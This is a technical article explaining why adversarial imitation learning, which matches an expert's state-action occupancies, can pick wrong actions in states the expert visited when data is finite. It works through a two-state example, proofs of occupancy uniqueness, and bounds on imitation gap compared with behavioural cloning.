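# Why matching an expert's state-action frequencies can select wrong actions, even in states the expert visited

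## Two ways to imitate an expert: copying actions and matching frequencies

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert rather than from a score. The recordings list the situations the expert met and what the expert did in each. There are two main ways to use them. The first is to train the program to choose what the expert chose in each situation. The second is to train it so that, when it runs, it meets each situation and takes each action there about as often as the expert did.

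With a limited number of recordings, a program can minimise the frequency-matching objective exactly and still choose the wrong action in a recorded situation where the expert did the same thing every time. Copying the expert's actions cannot produce this error.

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. The task lasts one step and has two states, X and Y, and two actions, go and stop. Each run starts in X or Y with probability 0.5. The expert always goes, which earns a reward of 1; stopping earns 0. The learner receives ten recorded runs, of which four start in X and six in Y. Uneven splits are common, since ten fair draws split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

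| State and action | Frequency in the recordings | Frequency under the expert's policy | Frequency under a policy that stops in X one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, go | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| X, stop | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y, go | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute differences from the recordings | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No policy can bring the total difference from the recorded frequencies below 0.2. Only half of all runs start in Y, so every policy's frequency of going in Y is at least 0.1 below the recorded 0.6. Frequencies add up to one, so the others must exceed their recorded values by at least 0.1 in total. The policy in the last column reaches the minimum of 0.2, so a learner that returns it has solved its problem exactly. But that policy stops in X one time in five. In the recordings, the expert chose to go in X four times and never stopped there, so plain copying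 gets X right, as it does Y.

### States, policies and occupancies

The example is a very small episodic Markov decision process, the standard model of a task that proceeds in steps and then restarts. Each episode has a fixed number of time steps, the horizon $H$. At step $h$ the agent is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, earns a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state $s_{h+1}$ with probability $P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, this probability does not depend on earlier ones. The list of states and actions from one episode is a trajectory. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state, and these probabilities may change between time steps.

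In the example, $H=1$, so a trajectory is a single state-action pair, such as (X, go). Xu and colleagues also study a longer version in which the agent stays in its starting state whatever it does. With $H=2$, a trajectory in that version could be (X, go, X, go).

The occupancy $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time step $h$. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call it the policy's statistical "footprint". Occupancies determine how well a policy does, because its expected total reward is

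$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h,\,s,\,a} r_h(s,a)\,d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

The policy enters this sum only through its occupancies. That makes them a natural thing to imitate when nobody has written the reward down.

The empirical occupancy $\hat d_h(s,a)$ is the fraction of the $N$ recorded expert trajectories that contain the pair $(s,a)$ at time step $h$. The second column of the table is an empirical occupancy with $N=10$. A state counts as visited at time step $h$ if at least one recorded trajectory passes through it at that step. Averaging occupancies over the time steps gives the pooled occupancy, a single table of frequencies for the whole episode.

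The usual measure of success is the imitation gap, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Theorists generally also average it over the random draw of recordings. For the ten recordings above, the expert earns 1 on average and the policy in the last column earns 0.9, so the gap is 0.1. Xu and colleagues assume a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in a given state at a given time step. This assumption is common in the theory, and it means that the recordings show the right action in every visited state.

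### Copying the recorded actions

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. Its objective is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{(s_h,a_h)\in\mathcal D}\log \pi_h(a_h\mid s_h),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of recorded trajectories. One can derive this from the likelihood of a whole trajectory. That likelihood is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\pi$, so they drop out. Cloning therefore needs no model of the environment and no access to it.

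When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the solution is simple. In a visited state,

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{\hat d_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\hat d_h(s,a')},$$

which is the share of visits on which the expert took that action. In a state without visits the objective does not constrain the policy at all, and one has to fill in something; Xu and colleagues use equal probabilities. The method is old enough to have served Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a baseline under the name "mimic the expert": repeat the recorded action where there is one, and act at random elsewhere. If the expert is deterministic, a single visit is enough to make the cloned policy exactly right in that state at that time step. All of its mistakes come from unvisited states.

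### Matching the recorded frequencies

Occupancy matching looks for the policy whose occupancy is closest to the empirical one:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H} D\big(d_h^\pi,\ \hat d_h\big).$$

Here $D$ is some measure of discrepancy between two distributions, and there are many to choose from. Xu and colleagues mostly analyse the sum of absolute differences, as in the last row of the table:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big|d_h^\pi(s,a)-\hat d_h(s,a)\big|.$$

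They call the method TV-AIL, after the total variation distance between distributions; "total variation matching" is the plainer name.

In large tasks the table of frequencies is too big to write out, so practical methods learn a second function, the discriminator, which scores state-action pairs. For total variation, the discriminator $c_h(s,a)$ takes values between $-1$ and $1$ and is trained to make its average score on the learner's pairs exceed its average score on the expert's pairs by as much as possible. The largest possible difference is exactly the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. In the example, the best discriminator for the policy in the last column gives $+1$ to stopping in X, where the learner's frequency is 0.1 too high, and $-1$ to going in Y, where it is 0.1 too low, for a difference of 0.2. The policy is then updated to reduce this difference.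 Researchers call this alternating process adversarial imitation learning. The discriminator is a way of computing the discrepancy, so even a perfectly trained one does not fix the problem in the two-state example.

The two methods need very different access to the environment. To find $d_h^\pi$ for a candidate policy, a matching learner must either have the transition probabilities or run the policy and count its visits. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner is given the probabilities. They note that in the usual robot and video-game benchmarks it is not, but it can estimate its own occupancy by interacting with the simulator. Because the learner in the example has the exact transition probabilities and optimises perfectly, neither bad simulation nor poor training can explain what it does in X. Other methods work without either kind of access. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues,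 2025) estimates from fixed recordings how often the expert visits each state-action pair, and uses that estimate as a reward for a learner that never interacts with the environment.

### Conditional and joint distributions

Every occupancy splits into two factors,

$$d_h^\pi(s,a)=d_h^\pi(s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s),$$

the probability of being in the state and the probability of the action given that state. Cloning fits the action probability alone, which is a conditional distribution. Occupancy matching fits the product, which is a joint distribution over states and actions.

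For state X in the same ten recordings, cloning computes $0.4/(0.4+0)=1$. The 0.4 cancels, so the result would be the same if two or seven of the ten runs had started in X. Matching compares $0.5\,\pi(\text{go}\mid \text{X})$ with 0.4, and $0.5\,\pi(\text{stop}\mid \text{X})$ with 0. The environment fixes the 0.5, and the 0.4 is the result of chance in ten draws. The learner can adjust only the action probability, and setting $\pi(\text{go}\mid \text{X})$ to 0.8 makes the product exactly 0.4, so an error in how often X occurs causes an error in what the learner does there.

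Xu and colleagues draw the distinction in a footnote, where they call the state-action distribution "marginal" rather than joint. They add that both principles lead to the expert's policy when there are infinitely many expert trajectories. The recorded state frequencies are then the true ones, and by a uniqueness theorem, a state-action distribution determines essentially one policy. Matching frequencies can therefore select wrong actions only when the data is finite, as it always is in practice.

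The state factor is also why people want to match occupancies. In a longer task, actions influence which states come next, so a policy that reproduces the joint distribution has to stay in the states the expert visits. Cloning does not impose this constraint, and one slip into an unrecorded state can lead to more, a problem known as compounding errors. Azad and colleagues give this as the main argument for matching. It is a good argument, but it concerns states the expert did not visit and is not a reason to give up the recorded action in a state the expert did visit.

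### From apprenticeship learning to current systems

Occupancy matching grew out of the idea of matching an expert's features instead of its state-action frequencies. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the unknown reward was a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether a car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. If a policy collects each feature in the same expected amount as the expert, it earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Their algorithm repeatedly chooses weights under which the expert earns more than every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. In their test on a 128-by-128 grid, each 16-by-16 block of cells was one feature, so the learner had to match 64 numbers instead of a frequency for each of 16,384 cells.

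Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the feature weights that make it look worst. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) used a linear program to search directly over occupancies, which was up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods. They also noted that when every state-action pair has its own feature, the quantities to match are the occupancies themselves. In that case, they wrote, the learner "knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others." Full occupancy matching is therefore apprenticeship learning with no assumptions about the reward.

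Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave the idea its modern form. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They proved that if the reward is inferred without any restriction, a policy trained on it has exactly the expert's occupancy. Their practical algorithm, GAIL, trains a neural network as the discriminator and measures closeness by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. It uses one table of frequencies for the whole episode, discounted so that later time steps count for less, and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy.

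Ho and Ermon saw that matching frequencies exactly would be a problem with finite data. In a large environment, most recorded frequencies are zero, so an exact match would prevent the learner from using any state-action pair missing from the recordings. They therefore penalised differences smoothly instead of requiring equality. Their warning is sound, but it concerns pairs with no data, whereas the learner in the two-state example makes its mistake in a state with four recordings.

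The approach is widely used in robotics. *FMP* (2026) describes a common method called adversarial motion priors, in which a discriminator learns to tell the robot's movements from a library of motion data, and its score is added to the task reward. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) applies this method with 90 clips of people dodging and four discriminators, one for each direction of escape. These discriminators take pairs of successive joint positions as input, without actions, and the task reward also influences what the robot learns, so a result about pure state-action matching applies only partly. Some recent work avoids adversarial training. *FMP* surveys several robot methods that replace the discriminator with a pretrained generative model, and *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a simulated car for staying near the expert's path, as a less computationally demanding substitute for occupancy matching.

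In language models, the newer application, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is behavioural cloning. Several groups now train against a discriminator, either instead of fine-tuning or after it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a model against a discriminator that tries to pick out the expert's answer from a pair, and reported gains over other methods that lack an automatic check of correctness. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses the discriminator's score as the only reward, while *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with a reward for verified answers.

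*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Its discriminator uses eight features of each answer, including length and ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the method is closer to Abbeel and Ng's than to full occupancy matching. Another language model judged the trained models' answers against the original model's, and the win rates exclude ties. With 4,000 demonstrations, cloning won 79.0% of comparisons, feature matching 72.1%, and cloning followed by feature matching 85.8%. With 500, feature matching did better than cloning, at 64.6% to 57.9%, though the error ranges overlap slightly.

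*Beyond Imitation* (2025) explains that a language model's next state is the old text plus the new token, so the environment adds no randomness. In the work of Wiliński and colleagues, as in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, the learner also answers the same prompts as the demonstrations. Its prompt frequencies can then equal the recorded ones by construction, 0.4 against 0.4, and the mismatch that caused the error in state X of the two-state example need not arise. The mismatch can still arise for a robot whose starting positions and disturbances vary randomly between episodes.

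## What exact matching guarantees, and when it leaves the policy undetermined

With unlimited recordings, the mismatch disappears, and a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancies exactly must act as the expert does in every state the expert visits. The proof shows which assumptions must fail for matching to select a wrong action.

### Recovering the policy by division

Since an occupancy is a state probability times an action probability, and action probabilities add up to one, adding the occupancies of all the pairs that share a state gives the probability of the state itself. If that probability is greater than zero, one can divide by it:

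$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d_h^\pi(s,a')}.$$

The right-hand side contains only occupancies, so two policies with the same occupancies take each action with the same probability in every state they can reach at that time step. For example, if the occupancy is 0.3 for the action "go" in state X and 0.1 for "stop" in X, every policy with these occupancies chooses "go" in X three times out of four.

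One can also start from a table and build a policy, provided that some policy can produce the table. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability that an episode starts in state $s$. The occupancies of any policy satisfy

$$\sum_a d_1(s,a)=\rho(s),\qquad \sum_a d_{h+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_h(s\mid s',a')\,d_h(s',a').$$

These equations are usually called the Bellman flow constraints. They mean that the environment determines where the agent starts, and after that the agent's earlier actions and the transition probabilities determine exactly how often it arrives in each state.

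Any non-negative table that satisfies the flow constraints can be produced by some policy. We can construct this policy using the division above, choosing actions arbitrarily where the denominator is zero. At the first step, it visits each state with probability $\rho(s)$, which is also the table's total for that state, so multiplying by the quotient gives the table's entries. If the policy reproduces the table at step $h$, the flow constraints ensure that its state probabilities at step $h+1$ also match the table's totals, and multiplying by the quotient again gives the entries. By induction, the policy reproduces the whole table.

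In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) take this theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. Syed and colleagues prove a version for tasks without a fixed end, where a single table covers all time steps and later steps count for less. In *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021) describe the theorem as the foundation of adversarial imitation learning, because it lets a learner search for a policy by searching for a distribution.

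### Equal occupancies earn equal rewards

A policy's expected total reward is the sum of $r_h(s,a)\,d_h^\pi(s,a)$ over all time steps, states and actions, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. Each occupancy is multiplied by a fixed reward, so the expected total reward is linear in the occupancies. For example, if one table of occupancies is the average of two others, its expected total reward is the average of theirs.

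The same is not true of averaging policies. Suppose an agent goes left or right twice, the state at the second step shows which way it went first, and only going right both times earns a reward of 1. An agent that tosses a coin once per episode, then goes right twice or left twice, earns 0.5 on average. Averaging the action probabilities of "always right" and "always left" gives an agent that tosses a coin at each step and earns only 0.25. Syed and colleagues show how to merge such policies correctly by averaging their occupancies, then dividing each state-action occupancy by the total for its state. The merged policy goes right half the time at the first step and always goes right again if it went right before, so it earns 0.5. Xu and colleagues point out that the matching problem can be non-convex in the policy because action probabilities at successive steps are multiplied together. A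 linear program over occupancies still solves it in polynomial time.

If the learner's occupancies equal the expert's at every time step, the sums that give their expected total rewards agree term by term, whatever the reward function. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) calls this value equivalence. The converse also holds. If the reward is 1 for one state-action pair at one time step and 0 for everything else, the expected total reward equals that pair's occupancy at that step. A policy that has the same expected total reward as the expert under every reward function must therefore have the expert's occupancies.

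The guarantee requires an additive reward, which is a sum of terms that each depend on one state, one action and one time step. A bonus for never visiting the same place twice is not additive. Occupancies also don't record how an expert's actions depend on earlier events in the episode.

Together, the two results imply that if a learner takes wrong actions in states the expert visits, it must have matched something other than the expert's true per-step occupancies.

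### States that the expert never reaches

The division is impossible where the expert's occupancy is zero, so the policy is unique only if every state has positive probability. Ho and Ermon state the theorem without this condition, as do Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation without recorded actions. Doko and colleagues and Sun and colleagues meet the condition by assuming that an episode can start in any state. This assumption is enough when one table covers all time steps, because the table includes the start of the episode. With a separate table for each step, it ensures positive probability only at the first step, since every action might lead to the same few states.

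*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that policies with the same occupancy agree in every state with positive occupancy, but can differ arbitrarily in other states. These differences do no harm as long as the environment stays the same, because a learner that matches the expert exactly never reaches those other states either. They matter when conditions change, for example if the learner has to start from positions in which the expert never started.

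This exception cannot explain a wrong action in a state the expert visited, because any state that appears in the recordings had a positive probability of appearing.

### Coarse features

When a learner matches average features instead of state-action frequencies, different policies can have the same feature averages. Suppose states X and Y again each have probability 0.5, but the expert goes in X and stops in Y. If the only feature is whether the agent goes, the expert's average is 0.5. A learner that stops in X and goes in Y has the same average but takes the wrong action in both states.

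Whether this matters depends on the reward. If the reward is a multiple of the feature, so that the agent earns the same for going in any state, the learner earns as much as the expert. If the reward is 1 for going in X or stopping in Y and 0 otherwise, the expert earns 1 and the learner earns nothing. Syed and colleagues wanted a policy at least as good as the expert's, and acknowledged that it "can be very different from the expert's policy."

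The choice of features matters more than their number. A single feature that equals 1 for the expert's action in each state, and 0 for every other action, averages 1 only under the expert's policy. But defining that feature requires already knowing what the expert does. More generally, Ho and Ermon argue that feature matching usually fails to produce expert-like policies unless the features are very carefully designed.

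### Recordings without actions

Some learners see only the states an expert passed through, and Burnwal and colleagues give practical reasons for this. A person can teach a robot by moving its arm by hand, but recording the corresponding motor torques can be difficult or impossible. A slow robot also cannot copy a fast robot's actions, though it may be able to pass through the same positions.

State frequencies alone can leave the expert's actions completely undetermined. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a counterexample in which actions don't affect the next state, so every policy has the same state frequencies. The same is true in the first two-state example, where the expert always goes. Each state has probability 0.5 whatever the learner does, so a learner that always stops matches the expert's state frequencies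 and earns no reward.

Matching pairs of successive states is more informative. The probability of being in $s$ at step $h$ and in $s'$ at the next step is

$$d_h^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a).$$

If each action leads to a different next state, these probabilities reveal the action. But if two actions lead to the same next state, only their combined probability enters the sum, so the learner can divide it between them in any proportion. For example, braking hard and coasting uphill may slow a car by the same amount. Choosing the wrong action doesn't reduce the reward if the reward depends only on the states, but it can reduce it substantially if the reward also depends on the action itself, such as the fuel it uses or the wear it causes.

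### Pooling over time steps

The pooled occupancy discards the order of events. The smallest example has one state, two time steps and two actions, and the expert plays $a_1$ and then $a_2$.

| Policy | Pooled frequency of $a_1$ | Pooled frequency of $a_2$ | Reward if $a_1$ always pays 1 | Reward if only the expert's action at each step pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: $a_1$, then $a_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
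| Reversed: $a_2$, then $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The reversed policy matches the expert's pooled occupancy exactly but takes the wrong action at both steps. For any $p$ from 0 to 1, a policy that plays $a_1$ with probability $p$ at the first step and $1-p$ at the second also matches it. More data cannot distinguish these policies, because the pooled frequencies are already exact.

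The fourth column shows why this can be harmless. If the reward is the same function $r(s,a)$ at every time step, it comes out of the sum over time:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\sum_{h=1}^H d_h^\pi(s,a)=H\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\bar d^{\,\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\bar d^{\,\pi}$ is the pooled occupancy. Policies with the same pooled occupancy then earn the same. Getting the order wrong costs reward only if the reward depends on the time step, as in the last column.

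If later steps are discounted, as in GAIl, the exact reversal of the expert no longer matches its frequencies, but a policy that is almost as wrong still does. Suppose the second step counts 0.99 as much as the first. The expert's total weight is then 1 on $a_1$ and 0.99 on $a_2$. A learner that plays $a_1$ with probability 0.01 at the first step and always at the second has the same totals, yet it is wrong 99% of the time at the first step and every time at the second. For tasks without an end, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines occupancy as the limit of the average frequency as the run grows longer. Under this definition, a policy in a one-state task could even take wrong actions for the first million steps without changing its occupancy.

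Ho and Ermon are entitled to their uniqueness theorem because they consider only policies that do not change over time. Among those, only the coin toss matches the pooled table. In general, dividing a pooled table gives

$$\frac{\sum_h d_h(s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s)}{\sum_h d_h(s)},$$

the average of the expert's action probabilities in that state, weighted by how likely the expert is to be there at each step. If the expert acts the same way at every step, the average is the expert's policy. If not, it is a blend that the expert may never have used. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows how general this substitution is in discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. There, even a policy that uses the whole history has the same pooled occupancy as some policy that uses only the current state, and so the same expected total reward.

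Including the time step in the state fixes this, because each state can then occur at only one step, and pooling no longer mixes data from different steps. A language model's state already includes the time step, since the text so far determines the number of tokens, but a robot's joint positions usually don't show how long it has been moving.

### Recorded frequencies that no policy can produce

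The remaining assumption is that the learner has the expert's true occupancies. With finite data it has only an estimate, which usually no policy can match exactly. In the ten recordings of the first two-state example, state X has a total frequency of 0.4, but the flow constraints require 0.5 because the environment starts half of all episodes there.

Collecting more data makes it less likely that any policy can reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly. The chance of an exactly even split between two equally likely starting states falls from a quarter with ten recordings to 8% with a hundred and 2.5% with a thousand, and it is zero with any odd number. The recorded frequencies still get closer to the true ones, with the expected sum of absolute differences falling from about 0.25 to 0.08 and 0.025 for the same numbers of recordings. Random transitions have the same effect at later steps.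 If the expert's action leads to either of two states with equal probability and seven of ten recordings go to the same one, no policy can produce that split unless another action changes the odds.

Exact matching is still possible in some tasks. If the starting state is fixed and both the transitions and the expert are deterministic, every episode is identical. One recording then contains the true occupancies, so the uniqueness theorem applies.

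More data can also fail to remove some errors, because the empirical table approaches the expert's occupancy only if the recordings are ordinary episodes of the expert at work. Doko and colleagues note that a teacher may instead concentrate on the hardest parts of a task, or supply unconnected state-action pairs. Their extreme case is a task with a few states and one demonstration of the right action in each. Cloning solves it immediately, but matching methods can fail because the demonstrations are spread evenly over the states, while the expert's visits may be distributed very differently.

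When no policy can produce the recorded table, the learner ends up with the nearest attainable one, and several may be equally near. The uniqueness theorem still applies, so only one policy produces the learner's table, even though that table differs from the expert's. In the two-state example, dividing each entry in the learner's table by its state's total gives that policy, which stops in X one time in five.

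### A bound on lost reward

For total variation matching, there is a general bound on how much reward the learner can lose by matching the nearest attainable table. Xu and colleagues trace this bound back to Abbeel and Ng and to Syed and Schapire. Let $d^E$ be the expert's true occupancy, $\hat d$ the recorded one and $d^\pi$ the learner's, and let $\|\cdot\|_1$ be the sum of absolute values over states and actions.

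Expected total reward is linear in occupancy and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)=\sum_{h,s,a}r_h(s,a)\big(d_h^E(s,a)-d_h^\pi(s,a)\big)\le\sum_h\|d_h^E-d_h^\pi\|_1.$$

The distance from expert to learner is at most the distance from the expert to the recordings plus the distance from the recordings to the learner:

$$\sum_h\|d_h^E-d_h^\pi\|_1\le\sum_h\|d_h^E-\hat d_h\|_1+\sum_h\|\hat d_h-d_h^\pi\|_1.$$

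The learner chose the policy nearest to the recordings, and the expert's own policy was among the candidates. The last sum is therefore no larger than the one before it, which gives

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)\le 2\sum_h\|\hat d_h-d_h^E\|_1.$$

The imitation gap is at most twice the summed estimation error. If the learner's optimisation stops within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the bound grows by $\varepsilon$.

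It remains to find how large the estimation error is. The recorded frequency of a state at a given time step is an average over $N$ independent episodes. Its variance is at most $d_h^E(s)/N$, so its expected absolute error is at most $\sqrt{d_h^E(s)/N}$. A deterministic expert takes one action per state, so there is one such error for each of the $|\mathcal S|$ states, however many actions there are. The state probabilities add up to one, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

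$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat d_h-d_h^E\|_1\le\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{d_h^E(s)}{N}}\le\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{N}}.$$

Summing over the $H$ time steps gives an expected imitation gap of at most $2H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many recordings. Swamy and colleagues derive the same rate in the same way.

The bound is often loose. In the two-state example it allows a gap of 0.4, but the learner's actual gap is 0.1. Dropping the factor of 2, which is unnecessary, would remove part of the slack. Occupancies add up to one at each step, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the gap is at most half of the total absolute difference. In long tasks the bound can be useless. Xu and colleagues tested total variation matching on a task with 20 states, 1,000 time steps and a single recording, in which a wrong action leads to states without reward for the rest of the episode. The summed estimation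 error was about 1,895, which makes the bound about 3,790, although no policy can lose more than 1,000 and the learner lost 0.71. The formula would require 800,000 recordings to guarantee a gap below 10 in a task of that size.

The only fact about the learner used in deriving the bound is that the learner's table is at least as close to the recordings as the expert's. A tighter constant would therefore not turn the bound into a statement about actions. The recorded actions have no special role, and an error in a state with a hundred recordings counts the same as an equally frequent error in a state with none.

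Small differences in occupancy can also hide large differences in behaviour. In a one-step task, a learner that takes the wrong action in state $s$ with probability $q$ moves an amount $d(s)\,q$ from the right action to the wrong one, which changes the table by $2\,d(s)\,q$ in total. If the learner's table is within a distance $\delta$ of the expert's, then

$$q\le\frac{\delta}{2\,d(s)}.$$

To recover a policy, we divide each state-action frequency by the probability of the state, so in a rare enough state even a small matching error $\delta$ allows any action.

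In a one-step task with 100 equally likely starting states and 1,000 recordings, the expected estimation error is at most $\sqrt{100/1000}\approx0.32$, so the inequalities place the learner's table within about 0.63 of the expert's. Always choosing the wrong action in one state changes the table by only 0.02, so the bound allows the learner to be wrong every time in 31 of the 100 states. Yet each state has ten recordings on average, and the probability that every state has at least one is above 99%, in which case cloning makes no mistakes.

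## Ties: many policies can match the recorded frequencies equally well

A general bound on lost reward doesn't show how badly a matching learner can behave in a state that appears in the recordings. There is an exact answer for one class of tasks, which Xu and colleagues study. Every state in these tasks is isolated and absorbing, so the agent stays in its starting state until the episode ends, whatever it does. The expert's action earns 1 at every step and any other action earns 0. The two-state task with ten recordings, four starting in X and six in Y, is the smallest interesting case.

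In these tasks the policy does not affect which state the agent is in, so $d_h^\pi(s)$ equals the starting probability $\rho(s)$ at every time step for every policy. The matching objective therefore splits into a separate problem for each state and time step, where the only choice is how often to take each action.

### Why the objective is flat

Take a single state at a single time step. Let $\rho$ be its true frequency, $\hat d$ its recorded frequency, and $p$ the probability that the learner takes the expert's action there. The expert is deterministic, so every other action has a recorded frequency of zero. The state then adds

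$$|\rho p-\hat d|+\rho(1-p)$$

to the total variation objective. The first term is the error on the expert's action, and the second is the error on all the other actions together. The table gives both terms for state X, where $\rho=0.5$ and $\hat d=0.4$, and the total for state Y, where $\rho=0.5$ and $\hat d=0.6$.

| Probability of going | X: error on "go" | X: error on "stop" | X: total | Y: total |
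|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In X, the expert's policy ties with the policy that stops one time in five, and so does every policy in between.

At $p=1$ in X, the learner's frequency of going is 0.5, above the recorded 0.4. Lowering $p$ to 0.9 moves 0.05 of probability from "go" to "stop". This reduces the error for going by 0.05 and increases the error for stopping by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. They keep cancelling until $p=0.8$, where the frequency of going equals the recorded 0.4. Below that point the learner goes too rarely and stops too often, so both errors grow. In Y, the learner goes less often than recorded even if it never stops, so any stopping increases both errors.

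The same argument covers every state in this class of tasks. If the recordings contain the state less often than its true frequency, the state is under-sampled, and all values

$$\frac{\hat d}{\rho}\le p\le 1$$

are optimal. If $\hat d\ge\rho$, only $p=1$ is.

The tie arises because total variation penalizes taking the expert's action slightly too often as much as taking an action the expert never took. With more than two actions, the learner can also divide the surplus, $\rho-\hat d$, among the wrong actions in any proportion.

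When $p$ lies strictly between 0.8 and 1, the learner takes each action in X more frequently than the expert does in the recordings, so the best discriminator scores both at $+1$ and favours neither.

Under this rule, the lower end of the interval is above zero in any state with a recording, so every optimal policy sometimes takes the expert's action there. If a state should appear ten times and appears seven times, $p$ can be anything from 0.7 to 1. If it appears only once, $p$ can be as low as 0.1. In a state with no recordings, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and the data give no more information for matching than for cloning.

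More recordings narrow the interval but don't close it. If the count of visits to X is one standard deviation below its expected value, the interval's lower end is about 0.68 with ten recordings, 0.90 with a hundred and 0.97 with a thousand. A cloned policy needs only one recording that includes X to be exactly right there.

### The cost of the worst optimal policy

At the bottom of its interval, the learner takes the expert's action in that state with total frequency $\hat d$, while the expert takes it with frequency $\rho$, so the learner loses $\rho-\hat d$ in reward there at each step. Summing these losses over the under-sampled states gives the largest imitation gap an optimal policy can have.

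The true and the recorded frequencies both add up to one, so the total shortfall in under-sampled states equals the total excess in the others. Each is half the sum of absolute differences. Hence, as Xu and colleagues prove,

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{optimal}}\big[V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)\big]=\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\|\hat d_h-d_h^E\big\|_1 .$$

For the ten recordings, this is half of 0.2, or 0.1, so the policy that stops in X one time in five is the worst optimal policy. The loss grows with episode length. If an agent cannot leave its starting state, the recorded frequencies are the same at every step, and a loss of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 over 100 steps.

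The triangle inequality gives a general bound of twice the estimation error, which is four times the loss in this example. No bound that holds for every task can be smaller by more than a constant factor, because the worst optimal policy here loses an amount proportional to the estimation error.

Matching frequencies can lose much more than cloning, even in the two-state task. Averaged over random draws of ten recordings, the worst policy among those that match the frequencies as well as possible loses about 0.12. Cloning makes a mistake only if all ten runs start in the same state, in which case it picks an action at random in the other state, for an average loss of 0.0005. With a hundred recordings, the average loss is 0.04 for the worst matching policy and about $4\times10^{-31}$ for cloning.

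### The lower bound and its tie-breaking assumption

A learner may return a better policy than the worst optimal one. The typical result depends on how the learner chooses among policies with equal scores. Xu and colleagues assume that it draws one uniformly at random. In an under-sampled state, the average value of $p$ is then the midpoint of its interval, and the expected gap is a quarter of the estimation error instead of half. For the ten recordings, $p$ in state X averages 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.05.

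The calculation draws $p$ uniformly from the interval, which is the same as drawing uniformly from all optimal policies only if there are two actions. With more actions, most optimal policies put most of the surplus on wrong ones, because there are more ways to do so. With $k$ wrong actions, a uniformly drawn optimal policy has on average $k/(k+1)$ of the worst-case loss, or nine tenths if there are ten actions in total. The theorem requires only two actions, because one hard task is enough to prove a lower bound.

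What remains is to choose starting probabilities that are hard to estimate. With such a choice the expected imitation gap is at least

$$c\,\min\left\{H,\ H\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{N}}\right\}$$

for some constant $c>0$. The general upper bound has the same form, so under this tie-breaking rule neither can improve except in the constant.

The two parts of the minimum come from different kinds of mistake. When there are few recordings relative to the number of states, the proof uses a task in which every state but one has probability $1/(|\mathcal S|+1)$, and it counts only states that never appear in the recordings. Cloning can't learn the expert's actions in those states either, so this part of the result doesn't favor cloning over matching.

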